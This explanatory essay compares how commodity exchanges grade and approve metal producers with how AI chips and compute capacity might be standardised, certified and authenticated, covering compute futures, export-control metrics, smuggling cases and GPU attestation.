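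Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced in July that capacity providers will answer requests for delivery through a common protocol, and that ComputeConnect will publish standard price adjustments for product version, memory configuration and location. These adjustments resemble Chicago's premiums and discounts for wheat. But Chicago also excludes some wheat at any price, while Architect's announcement sets no minimum standard, so a delivery is acceptable whenever the buyer agrees to take what a provider offers.

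A buyer who can refuse delivery has little reason to fear being given the cheapest version, but that freedom also weakens the link between the price of futures and the price of real capacity. In Chicago, a seller can force delivery on a buyer, and that threat keeps the two prices together. An exchange-for-physical deal requires both sides to agree, so if futures are too expensive, a GPU owner who wants to sell them and deliver capacity may find nobody who wants that particular cluster. The blogger MoonRunner, whom Markets Media quotes, thinks a market backed by delivery could become its own benchmark, but only if the delivery mechanism works. MoonRunner adds that suppliers and traders would have to arrive at about the same time.

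### One unit for every chip

All these contracts use a unit tied to a particular chip. An hour on an H100 and an hour on a B200 are different goods with different prices. Cahill explains that how much work each chip does depends on the task, numerical precision, memory, the connections between chips and the software. CME and Ornn therefore keep a separate index for each chip model and do not convert everything into a common measure of arithmetic.

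The CFTC also mentions a stated volume of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, as a possible unit. With a token price, the buyer would not need to consider the hardware. But a token from a small model is worth less than one from a large model, so the exchange would need to grade models, which change faster than chips.

Governments have more use for a common unit, because they need to compare chips from different makers and add up the contents of a data centre. US export controls have one, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and takes the highest result for any number format. Nvidia's published peak for the SXM version of the H100 is about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

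989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the score is the same:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The score includes the bit length because a maker could otherwise double a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. US rules adopted in 2023 set the main threshold for control at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

TPP does not measure memory performance. Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for sale in China under those rules, has a peak of about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under a lower threshold of 2,400. Yet the H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text with a large model. The H20 could therefore match or beat the H100 at some kinds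 of work with only 15% of its TPP. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Officials had found that their grade left out an important property, as grain traders had with StarLink corn.

TPP also measures only a single chip's theoretical peak performance. The scores of 10,000 chips add up to the same total whether a fast network connects them or they sit in crates. That may be acceptable for an upper limit on what an owner could do, because the owner could buy a network later. But TPP would work badly as a unit for trade, because sellers would deliver whichever chip offered the most arithmetic per dollar, however little memory it had.

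### Chips age and hours expire

MoonRunner writes that "a barrel is a barrel forever", whereas the benchmark chip changes about every 18 months. CME planned to list contracts for 36 months ahead, long enough for the benchmark chip to change twice. The last contract in the first set would have covered September 2029, when the H100 will be about seven years old.

A contract can remain useful as its chip ages. An H100-hour in 2029 will be the same good as an H100-hour today, only cheaper, and GPU owners and those who lend against the chips want to insure against that fall in rents. But as owners retire old chips and customers move to new ones, fewer rentals will feed the index, making it easier for one provider to influence. The exchange can respond by listing a contract on the new model and letting trading in the old one decline. CME's pairing of the H100 and B200 suggests it expects to do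 this. The move away from older chips may also be slow. Compute Exchange, a marketplace that Li also runs, told Markets Media that it saw growing demand for them, particularly H100s and A100s.

A government certifier could not drop an old grade so easily, because ten thousand H100s can still train a model after traders lose interest in them.

Unused hours are also worth reselling before they expire. SF Compute says its customers recover, on average, 25% of what they spend by reselling unused capacity.

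Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so its price in one month is less closely tied to its price in the next than the price of wheat is. A trader who finds December wheat futures too expensive can buy wheat now and keep it until then. Finance Magnates describes a working paper, based on data from Silicon Data and Ornn, which finds that this link breaks down for computing capacity. Futures prices depend instead on the rents traders expect, plus a premium for bearing risk. Longer rental agreements may set only an upper bound on futures prices, probably because someone with a lease covering December can sell December futures when they cost more than the lease, but a trader without a lease has no stored hours to sell when futures are too cheap.

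Electricity has the same property, and the CFTC cites it as a precedent. Power markets solved part of the problem by trading electricity for delivery at named places and times. Cahill considers electricity a closer model than oil, which is the comparison exchange executives prefer. Harrison expects compute to end up somewhere between the two. Markets Media's *Nodal Exchange, Compute Desk to Launch Compute Futures* (2026) reports that Nodal, a power exchange that specialises in electricity futures for particular locations, also plans to list GPU futures.

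The parallel with power markets helps with specifying time and place but not quality. A megawatt-hour at a given point on the grid is the same whether it came from a dam or a gas plant, so power markets have never needed a grade as long as SF Compute's list. Two GPU-hours in the same building can differ in most of the ways on that list.

### How precise the grade has to be

Harrison replies to the sceptics that an imperfect hedge is still useful if it removes enough risk to be worth its cost. He points out that buyers can draw natural gas from about 130 places in the United States, yet the standard futures contract uses only one of them, Henry Hub in Louisiana. A company in another state hedges with Henry Hub futures and accepts any remaining difference between its local price and the Henry Hub price.

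The value of an imperfect hedge depends on how closely a company's own rent moves with the futures price. If the correlation between changes in the two is ρ, the best possible hedge removes a fraction ρ² of the variance. Suppose a company rents H200s in one region and hedges with H100 futures, and the correlation is 0.8. The hedge removes 64% of the variance and makes a typical swing in cost 40% smaller. Many companies would pay for that. But most rents are private, so it is hard to know whether the real correlation is anywhere near 0.8. It could also fall sharply in a shortage of one type of chip, which is when the company would most need the hedge.

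An export official needs certificates to be accurate for every shipment, not just on average. A hedger who is overcharged on one rental may be undercharged on the next, but accurate paperwork on other shipments does not make up for one that reaches the wrong country. Errors in export certificates are also unlikely to be random, because smugglers will look for whatever the certificate fails to check.

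On other matters a government can be much less exact than a trader. It doesn't need to know a chip's rental price, how quickly support staff respond or how long the contract runs. Even the type of board may not matter. The PCIe version of the H100 has a TPP of about 12,100 and the SXM version 15,800, both far above the 2023 threshold of 4,800. That difference could ruin a futures contract, but it would not change whether either board needed a licence.

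Region and identity matter more for export control than for trading. A hedger can treat a site in Asia as an imperfect substitute for one in Texas, but under export control the country may determine whether the sale is legal. A market can also work quite well between strangers. Under NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, which govern a marketplace for GPU capacity, customers see the technical specifications, region and available capacity, but not the provider's name. The provider does not learn the customer's name until it accepts the request. NVIDIA hides the names so that the two sides will choose on technical merit. Once they sign a contract, however, they must tell NVIDIA how much capacity it covers and when it starts, which gives NVIDIA a record of the deal that an outside index publisher would not have.

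## Approving the maker: metal brands and chip firms

A written grade is useful only if somebody checks the goods against it. SF Compute does this by testing every cluster, which can take days. Metal exchanges avoid most of that work by examining the producer once and then accepting metal that carries its name. The LME has 363 approved brands from 48 countries, including 85 copper brands.

### How a copper brand joins the list

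The LME's *Guidance Notes for Copper-Grade A Brands* describe an application in two stages, paperwork and then tests. The producer must have been in business for at least a year, and its plant must be able to make 15,000 tonnes of copper a year, enough for 600 LME lots. Each listing covers a single plant, so a company with two plants needs two brand names. The producer applies through an LME member or an LME-approved intermediary called a Brand Lister, and pays a non-refundable fee of $65,000.

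Stage one is mostly about the company. The producer sends audited accounts for three profitable years, or a letter of support and similar accounts from its parent company, and shows a net worth of at least $2 million. It also sends a diagram of its production process, three months of chemical results, a sample of the clip or strap that carries the brand name, and a paper on how it samples and analyses its own metal, including its detection limit for each impurity. It lists the rod mills that bought its copper in the past year and agrees that the LME may ask them about it.

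The financial checks make sense because the producer must promise to investigate quality complaints with no time limit, and a bankrupt smelter could not keep that promise.

If the papers are in order, the LME's Copper Committee decides whether the brand can go forward to testing. The LME also announces the application to the market. In July, for example, its *Application to List Copper* (2026) announced to members that Minmetals Copper (Hunan) had applied to list the TORCH-C brand. Under the *Rulebook* (2026), no listing is valid until the details have been on display for 28 days.

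In stage two, factories that make copper wire rod test the metal. The producer nominates three of them from an LME list, subject to the committee's approval, and sends them copper in 200-tonne lots. The factories cast it into rod, making sure no other brand in the furnace contaminates it, and measure its chemistry, its electrical conductivity and how far the wire stretches. They send the results straight to the LME. The trial shows whether the copper works in its main use, which chemical analysis alone would not.

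The procedure has two weak points. Some of the approved testers, including Aurubis and Jiangxi Copper, also refine copper, so an applicant may be sending its metal to a competitor. The producer can also send its best metal for testing, unless the LME orders an independent firm to pick the test metal at random.

The procedure for aluminium, lead, zinc, nickel and tin gives independent inspectors a larger role. The LME's *Further Consultation on Physical Markets Enhancements* (2026) describes how a specialist firm, called a listed sampler and assayer, visits each of two testing factories and takes samples. A second firm analyses duplicate samples of the same metal.

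### A shorter track record

Until this year, a plant had to produce metal for 12 months before its owner could apply for listing, unless an LME committee made an exception. In July the LME proposed cutting the period to six months. The exchange acknowledged that a new plant needs time to reach stable quality, particularly while it is increasing output, but argued that faster listing would make the exchange's contracts more liquid.

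A copper producer can now apply after six months of operation, but the tests can't begin until the plant has run for 12, so the change only lets the paperwork start earlier. For aluminium, lead, zinc, nickel and tin, six months is enough for the whole process, although the LME can demand a longer record if quality looks unsteady. Producers of these metals can also choose a lighter test, in which one of the two test lots stays at their own plant and an inspector samples it there. If they do, they must supply a letter from a customer vouching for the metal.

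LME (2026) adopted the proposals after receiving six responses. The trade publication FOW reported the decision on 24 November (Jakubowski, 2026, *LME streamlines metal brand listing process and introduces new marking rules*).

The LME had already eased its testing rules for new brands of nickel and lead. The nickel change came after prices doubled within hours on 8 March 2022, the exchange cancelled that day's trades, and trading volumes slumped. Mining Weekly's *LME expects more fast-track listings after approval of new nickel brand* reports that the LME cut the waiting time for nickel brands as part of a plan to revive the market. An exchange earns more when more metal qualifies, so it has a reason to approve makers quickly. A government that wanted chips to flow to allies might also be under pressure to approve chip firms quickly.

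Even so, the LME rarely adds brands. The news service Mondo Visione reports five new ones in the first half of 2026, including GRAVITA M, a lead brand approved in June.

### A certificate for each batch

A brand listing indicates the usual quality of a plant's metal. A certificate of analysis covers particular lots and lists their brand and production cast reference, a number given to each batch. Anyone who handles the metal should be able to match the number on it to the one on the certificate.

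The LME recognises two kinds of electronic certificate. A warehouse or LME member can create a "basic" certificate by uploading a paper one. Only the producer can create an "enhanced" certificate, which starts as a digital record at the plant. The distinction matters because anyone who copies a paper certificate could alter it. According to Mondo Visione, the LME's system held 18.2 million electronic records by mid-2026, of which 14.2 million were enhanced.

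Copper has lagged behind the other metals. The LME announced in July that, from 1 January 2030, copper will need an electronic certificate and a permanent cast reference before warehouses can issue new warrants for it. Many producers currently put the reference on a label. Copper labels cause more trouble than labels on other metals, and the LME thinks this is because forklift prongs slide under copper bundles. New brands of aluminium, lead and zinc will also need permanent marks.

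Producers who don't want to buy marking machines may write the cast reference on the copper by hand. The reference is meant to stop honest people losing track of a batch, and handwriting is good enough for that. It does little against a forger, who could copy a genuine number onto other copper. The number would match a genuine certificate, so somebody would have to notice it was in use twice to detect the forgery.

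### Staying on the list and leaving it

A listed copper producer signs an undertaking to keep its metal as good as the test lots, to report any important change in ownership, finances or production, and not to stop anyone delivering its brand to the LME. The LME can audit the plant at any time and occasionally asks producers to reaffirm their promises. The guidance notes contain no schedule for further tests. If a buyer complains, the LME can stop new deliveries until the producer proves the quality of its metal. The rulebook gives the LME wide discretion over listings and excludes its liability for them, so a buyer of bad copper cannot sue the LME for approving the brand.

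Temporary suspension and permanent delisting work in much the same way. From a set date, usually at least three months ahead, warehouses can no longer issue warrants for the brand. Existing warrants stay valid until their holders cancel them. For example, the LME's *Delisting of Copper* (2026), a notice of 4 August, gave 3 November as the last day for new warrants on FHG, a Glencore Nikkelverk brand. Holders of existing FHG warrants could still deliver them, but anyone who took the metal out of the warehouse after that date could not put it back on warrant.

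This protects people who bought the metal in good faith. It would not suit a list of AI chips if a maker were removed for understating what its chips could do, because the chips already in use would be the main concern.

In January 2024 the LME planned to suspend or delist 10% of its brands because their producers had not filed reports on responsible sourcing (Mining.com, *LME to suspend 10% of listed metals brands*). In 2018 it suspended the Russian aluminium producer Rusal for political reasons (Engineering News, *LME to suspend Rusal's aluminium from approved brand list*).

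A producer that loses its listing can still sell to factories, but it loses a buyer of last resort. The LME says this was valuable in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly wiped out demand and producers could deliver to the exchange instead. The producer's customers may also pay more to borrow against the metal, because a lender can no longer count on selling it quickly.

### The examination for gold refiners

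The London gold market has a stricter list, LBMA's Good Delivery List, which names the refiners whose large bars London vaults will accept. At the end of 2025 the list had 104 refiners, 66 of them for gold, and LBMA was considering 14 applications, according to LBMA's *Annual Report 2025*.

LBMA's *For Good Delivery Listing* (2026), the application form, requires a refiner to have existed for at least five years and refined the metal for at least three. A gold refiner must normally produce 10 tonnes a year and have a net worth of £15 million. It also needs a letter about its standing from its country's central bank or, if the bank won't write one, from a body such as a ministry or a well-known commercial bank. The refiner Shenzhen Zhonghenglong joined the gold list in August, 29 years after its founding (GJEPC, 2026, *LBMA adds China’s Shenzhen Zhonghenglong to Gold Good Delivery List*).

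LBMA then tests the refiner's laboratory before it examines any of the refiner's gold. It sends 24 small samples, with purities between about 995.0 and 999.9 parts per thousand, and gives the refiner ten working days to measure them. LBMA already has reference values from at least three referees, which are established refiners it appoints for this work. The applicant's results must be within 0.05 parts per thousand of the reference value for samples of 999.5 or above, and within 0.15 for the rest. Up to three results can miss these limits if none is off by more than 0.25 and the errors aren't biased in one direction.

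On a 400-ounce bar, an error of 0.15 parts per thousand is 0.06 ounces of gold, or just under two grams. The examination has to be this strict because buyers pay for the fine gold in a bar, as measured by the refiner's own assay. An honest refiner with a poor laboratory would charge them for the wrong amount. A consistent bias is more harmful than scattered errors, which tend to cancel out over many bars.

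A refiner that passes sends five bars to London. One carries the refiner's stamp, and the other four carry only a code from LBMA, which sends two to each of two referees. The referees take samples from the bars, melt one bar completely and check another for impurities. Like some of the LME's copper testers, they may be judging a competitor, but they don't know who made the bars, and the applicant doesn't know who is testing them.

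### Retesting every three years

LBMA's *Good Delivery List Rules* (2026) require every refiner, including the referees, to undergo "proactive monitoring" every three years. A supervisor from an inspection firm watches the refiner take a "dip sample" of molten metal from a normal production batch just before casting. The refiner divides it into eight pieces and assays one. The supervisor sends two to LBMA, which forwards them to referees without the refiner's name, and seals the other five as spares. LBMA then compares the results. LBMA immediately suspends a refiner that fails two rounds in a row.

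The test is a limited defence against fraud because the refiner learns about it in advance, has a month to begin, and chooses a supervisor from LBMA's list and pays them. A refiner that wanted to cheat could prepare one good batch. LBMA says the monitoring is designed mainly to reassure buyers about quality, and it probably works well for a refiner whose standards have slipped by accident.

Outside these rounds, refiners must report their output and net worth and undergo an audit of where their gold comes from every year. They must also give at least a month's notice of a change in ownership, location, production process or the marks on their bars. LBMA can call in bars for retesting if it doubts a refiner's assays or is dissatisfied with the bars' appearance.

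A refiner suspended for more than 12 months moves to a "Former List". Bars made before that date usually remain acceptable, unless the refiner broke the rules on sourcing or sanctions. A vault can tell whether a bar was made before that date from the month and year stamped on it.

### Why so little testing is enough

LBMA's refiners produced 4,355 tonnes of gold in 2023. Each of the 66 gold refiners goes through one round every three years, so LBMA runs about 22 rounds a year, or roughly one for every 200 tonnes of gold produced (about 16,000 large bars).

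Such thin testing can work if the process is steady and the maker has something to lose. Molten gold mixes well, so a small sample represents the whole batch, and a refinery that made good bars last month will probably make good ones next month. As for the maker, suppose it can save an amount G each year by cutting corners. If the yearly chance of getting caught is p and the listing is worth V, cheating does not pay as long as:

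p × V > G

Suppose a smelter makes 15,000 tonnes of copper a year and could save $10 a tonne, or $150,000 a year, by refining less carefully. If its listing is worth $5 million (this figure and the $10 are invented), a chance of more than 3% a year of being caught and delisted is enough to deter it. The exchange therefore needs to test less when a listing is worth more.

Buyers of the metal do most of the detection, at no cost to the exchange. Factories melt the copper and draw it into wire, and they complain if the wire snaps, so in effect they test nearly every lot. Buyers of AI chips would also complain about a chip that was too slow, but not about one that was faster than its export papers stated. The probability of detecting that kind of cheating, p, would depend almost entirely on the certifier's own checks.

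The inequality also describes only a maker who is on the list. A forger has no listing to lose.

### Pure gold with a false stamp

In August 2019 Reuters reported that forgers had been stamping gold bars with the marks of Swiss refineries that had not made them. All four of Switzerland's leading refiners had identified such bars, and some had turned up in the vaults of JPMorgan, one of the largest banks in the gold market. Executives told Reuters that the industry had found at least 1,000 of them, worth about $50 million. The forgeries were one-kilogram bars, smaller than the bars covered by the Good Delivery List, but the trade trusts a refiner's stamp on both.

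These bars were real gold of very high purity, whereas counterfeits are usually a cheap metal coated with gold, which an assay exposes. Reuters' sources believed that the forgers wanted to sell smuggled or illegally mined gold, which a reputable refiner would have refused. Testing a drill sample would have confirmed the bars' purity but not exposed the false claim about where the gold came from.

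According to Reuters, JPMorgan discovered the problem in 2017, when staff found two bars with the same identification number. If the forgers had used a different number for each bar, the bank might have had no reason to look more closely. The head of Valcambi, one of the four refiners, thought that thousands more fake bars could be in circulation.

Buyers needed a way to check with the refiner whether it had made a particular bar, and the check had to depend on something harder to copy than a stamp. Removing the Swiss refiners from an approved list would have punished the victims, and better purity tests would not have helped.

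The alleged Super Micro fraud was the reverse, with dummy servers carrying labels meant to look genuine. A speed test would have exposed those servers immediately, but it would not expose a working chip that carried another chip's serial number. A smuggler could use such a chip to hide that the registered one had left the country.

### Washington's lists of chip firms

The US government already keeps approved lists for the chip industry, though it created them for a narrower purpose. They grew out of a problem at TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC knew what it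 had manufactured but had relied on Sophgo to say what the chip was for.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, responded with what the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with the three-dimensional transistors that such processes use. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export one must presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and must get a licence wherever the controls require one, unless one of these conditions applies:

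| Who vouches for the chip | What they must establish |
| --- | --- |
| An approved or authorised designer | The designer's own classification of the chip, which the foundry may accept |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| An approved packaging company | The same limit of 30 billion |

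For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each piece of silicon by the density of the manufacturing process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre piece has 30 billion, which is already too many. If a package contains several pieces, their counts are added together. Packaging companies therefore have their own list, because a designer could have a foundry make several small pieces and another firm join them into one large chip.

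Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many for any packaging company to clear it. The processor in Apple's most powerful laptops of 2023 had 92 billion, though it was not a data-centre chip. Transistor count is therefore only a rough measure of whether a chip is meant for AI, and for large chips that are not, the rule relies on the designer's own statement.

When BIS issued the rule, it named 24 approved packaging companies and 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. Other firms can apply for approval. The rule also created a category of "authorised" designers, which at first covered any designer that had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of many friendly countries and had no parent company in China or another embargoed country. A foundry that makes chips for authorised designers has to collect information on them and report it to BIS.

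The foundry rule outlasted the AI diffusion rule, a related set of limits issued the same week, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would withdraw. As published, the foundry rule was due to end the blanket status for authorised designers on 13 April 2026. After that, a designer not on the approved list would have to apply for a place, and would count as authorised for 180 days while BIS considered the application.

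### What a chip maker's approval could cover

The US lists resemble the metal lists in form, but they certify something different.

| | LME brands | Good Delivery List | US chip lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 363 brands | 104 refiners | 33 designers and 24 packaging companies at the start |
| What the certifier examines | The company, then metal from one plant | The company, its laboratory and its bars | The company |
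| Routine retesting | None scheduled | Every three years | None |
| Cost of removal to the maker | No new warrants | London vaults refuse its new bars | Foundries presume its advanced chips are controlled |

BIS approves chip designers without laboratory testing of their chips. Approval means that the government is willing to trust the company's description of its chips. This trust is a reasonable answer to the Sophgo problem, in which a customer may have lied about a design, but it provides no evidence about any individual chip.

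A certifier could adapt LBMA's examination to check chip makers' own testing. Chip makers already test every chip before they ship it and sort chips by performance, so the certifier would not need to repeat all that work. It could send the maker a set of chips that independent laboratories had already measured, withhold the results, and see whether the maker's figures agreed. If they did, it could rely on the maker's records for the rest, with occasional blind checks.

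The LME's timetable would be too slow for AI chips. A copper plant has to run for a year before testing begins, and by then a new chip would be well on its way to being replaced. A certifier would have to approve the chip company's design and testing methods, and treat each new model as a change the company must report in advance, as LBMA does with new bar marks and refining processes.

A chip certifier would also find it harder to carry out a threat of removal. The LME could plan to drop 10% of its brands because the other 90% would keep the market supplied. If Nvidia broke the rules, removing it would disrupt most of the AI industry, including the government's own suppliers, and Nvidia would know that. In the inequality, V is enormous, but the chance that the certifier would follow through is small. The metal lists offer a partial remedy, since both approve a specific site instead of a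 whole company. A chip certifier could likewise suspend one packaging plant or one product line.

But most of what worries governments happens after a chip leaves its maker. A copper cathode doesn't change after it leaves the smelter until someone melts it, but the owner of an AI chip can install new software on it, move it to another server or sell it abroad. Workshops in China have rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. Approving Nvidia as a designer gives no assurance about such a card, even though its processor is genuine.

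Refiners and chip makers also have different incentives after a sale. A Swiss refiner loses business when a forger uses its stamp, so it has good reason to help expose the forgery. A chip maker, however, has already been paid in full for a chip that later reaches a smuggler, and stricter checks might reduce its sales. But unlike the refiner, it can build a secret key into each chip at the factory and later use the key to recognise that chip without relying on a label.

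## Proving which chip it is

Server builders already put a serial number on a sticker on each server, and chip makers mark the package around each chip with their logo, a part number and production codes. These marks help honest owners keep records, but they are weak evidence when an owner wants to deceive an inspector, so a certifier would rather rely on a secret key inside the chip.

### Stickers and hair dryers

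The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly got their labels. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras in the buyer's warehouse recorded a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to dummies and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty.

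Super Micro's compliance team had inspected the buyer's stock four months earlier and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege the team was looking at dummies. If the stickers on the dummies came from the real servers, comparing the numbers on them with Super Micro's sales records would have shown no discrepancy.

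Smugglers can also hide a genuine chip by relabeling it. In a Texas case, workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with labels from "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* adds that the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. A customs officer looking for Nvidia's name would have let the GPUs through.

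Printed serial numbers can become unusable without any fraud. TechSpot's *Nvidia rejects RTX 5090 warranty claim because the card's serial number faded* (2026) reports that Nvidia refused to replace a faulty RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, because its serial number had faded.

### Seven kinds of counterfeit

A dummy server is a crude fake, but most counterfeit electronics contain a real chip whose age, model or history is misrepresented. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) divides counterfeits into seven classes that other researchers also use.

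| Class | What the buyer gets |
| --- | --- |
| Recycled | A used chip, repackaged to look new |
| Remarked | A chip with false markings, usually those of a better one |
| Overproduced | A chip that a contract factory made without the designer's permission |
| Out of specification | A chip that failed its maker's tests |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of the design |
| Tampered | A chip that someone has altered, for example by adding a hidden circuit |
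| Falsely documented | A chip with forged papers, such as a safety certificate |

Recycled chips account for more than 80% of the counterfeit market, according to *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021). Like the gold bars with forged Swiss stamps, they are real material sold with a false claim about it.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how easily a buyer could end up with such parts. For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), GAO staff invented a company, joined two online trading platforms and ordered 16 military-grade electronic parts. Neither platform contacted the company's references. None of the 16 parts was legitimate. A laboratory judged 12 to be suspect counterfeits, its strongest verdict, and the other four carried part numbers that matched no real product.

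The laboratory needed several methods to reach its conclusions. All seven parts that GAO had ordered as rare or obsolete failed a visual inspection, but all seven passed a soldering test and six had the right dimensions. One was supposed to be a signal-switching chip used in at least 63 weapon systems. A solvent stripped its surface and revealed traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number. GAO had looked for cheap, hard-to-find parts, which are likely to be faked, and it warned readers not to infer from its sample how common fakes are.

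A chip that works may still be counterfeit. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* analyses 748 parts that companies and laboratories reported in 2025 to ERAI, a firm that tracks suspect components. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24% had passed electrical tests and 12% had failed them. The rest apparently had no electrical result on file, so two in three of the parts with a result had passed. The true share may be higher, because people who report a bad part often leave out the tests it passed.

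Paper evidence, like stickers, can be forged. Heinichen's *When Documentation Becomes THE Risk* describes a contract manufacturer that gave customers test reports forged in the name of an independent laboratory.

### Fake and rebuilt GPUs

The best-documented GPU fakes are consumer graphics cards. This year a customer bought a used RTX 4090 on eBay and sent it for repair. Someone had ground the original markings off the processor and memory chips and laser-engraved the correct ones for an RTX 4090. The card did not work, but the repairer found clear signs of fraud only under a microscope, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake*. Another customer paid about $1,400 each for cards that turned out to contain processors from the previous generation (Thubron, *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*). In June a Chinese dealer complained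 of buying a card whose processor was a piece of plastic (TechSpot, *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies*, 2026).

Switching these cards on would have exposed the fraud. Akhoundov suggests that high-end AI parts are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated. That seems right for a fake that has to perform like an H100, since few factories could make such a chip.

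Used and rebuilt chips are a more realistic problem. TechRadar, citing Reuters, reports that about a dozen small firms, mainly in Shenzhen, repair Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips, many of them worn by years of constant use. One firm said it repaired up to 500 a month. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found shops that salvage parts from the dead boards of banned GPUs. After such a repair, a genuine processor may be on a board that was originally built with a different one, and the sticker may not match either of them.

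Laboratory tests could resolve some of these cases, but Guin and colleagues point out that they take so much time and money that companies struggle to use them. Most methods also catch only one class of counterfeit, according to *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019). None of these methods would help an inspector tell one genuine H100 from another.

### How a chip signs for itself

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but not produce them. If each chip has its own private key, called the device key, and never reveals it, a valid signature shows which chip replied.

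The process starts at the factory, where the maker installs a device key and signs a device certificate, a small file that contains the matching public key. A second certificate authenticates the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root key that the maker guards closely. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows such a chain for the ConnectX-9, an adapter that connects servers to a network. Three of the chain's four certificates are part of the device's software image. Nvidia adds the fourth during manufacture and stores it in write-protected memory.

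When the device starts, it measures its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) by computing a hash, a short number derived from the code. Changing a single character of the code produces a completely different hash. On BlueField-3, a more powerful network device, NVIDIA puts hashes of the hardware configuration and the firmware into further certificates.

A verifier who wants to check the chip sends it a fresh random number, known as a nonce. The chip combines the nonce n with its measurements m, signs both with its device key (or a key that the device key vouches for), and sends back:

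m, Sign(n, m)

The nonce prevents an owner from recording a good reply, selling the chip and replaying the recording to the next inspector. In SPDM, the industry standard that Nvidia uses, the nonce is 32 bytes long, which allows 2²⁵⁶ different values, too many for anyone to prepare a reply to each one.

The verifier then makes four checks:

1. The certificates lead back to the maker's root key, and the maker has not revoked any of them.
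2. The signature matches the public key in the chip's certificate.
3. The signed nonce is the one the verifier sent.
4. The measurements match the reference values that the maker has published for that firmware.

On an H100, the request passes through the driver, the software that lets the server's operating system use the GPU. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, traces the request from the driver to a small processor on the GPU that returns the signed measurements. The driver runs on the owner's machine, so a dishonest owner could alter it. But an altered driver could only block the reply or pass it on, because it can't access the device key.

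### Nvidia's verifier

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verifier returns for a GPU. They include an overall pass or fail, the hardware model, a unique identifier, and the versions of the driver and the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. Other fields show whether the GPU started securely and whether its debugging functions were on. An optional field identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs together at high speed. An inspector might use it to work out which GPUs can share a job, which total processing performance does not show.

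Nvidia provides reference values through a public service, with a separate file for each release. A page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how to query the service and gives examples, including driver 535.104.05 for the H100's family of processors. A match means that the chip runs code that Nvidia released, though that code could still have flaws.

Nvidia can revoke a certificate or put it on hold, and the verifier reports the reason. Revocation makes a chip fail its next check even if the owner bought it years ago, whereas delisting a copper brand leaves existing warrants valid. The chip keeps working, so revocation matters only to someone who asks for the check.

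Few owners have to run an attestation check today. Nvidia built GPU attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data on a machine that somebody else controls. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the feature began with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that the newer Blackwell generation would follow. On the H100, it works only if the chip is in a special mode and the server's main processor has matching protections from Intel or AMD. Nvidia's list of attestation results is also out of date, since one check passes only for GPUs from the Hopper generation or the older Ampere generation and its entry doesn't mention Blackwell.

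Intel and AMD offer the same kind of signed report for their server processors, and Nvidia has extended it to several network adapters and a switch chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed Caliptra, an open design for a circuit that gives a chip its own identity key and lets it sign measurements. A certifier could require any maker to include such a circuit, but older accelerators without one would need another method to identify them.

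### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a key the maker vouched for is in use now. If the key has never left its chip, that chip is switched on and can receive the verifier's message.

This defeats several types of counterfeit. Someone who copies a chip's design does not get a certified key. A remarked chip reports its true model. Overproduced and rejected chips fail if the maker withholds certificates from them. But recycled chips pass because they keep their keys even when worn out, and a chip with altered circuits may also pass if its firmware is unchanged.

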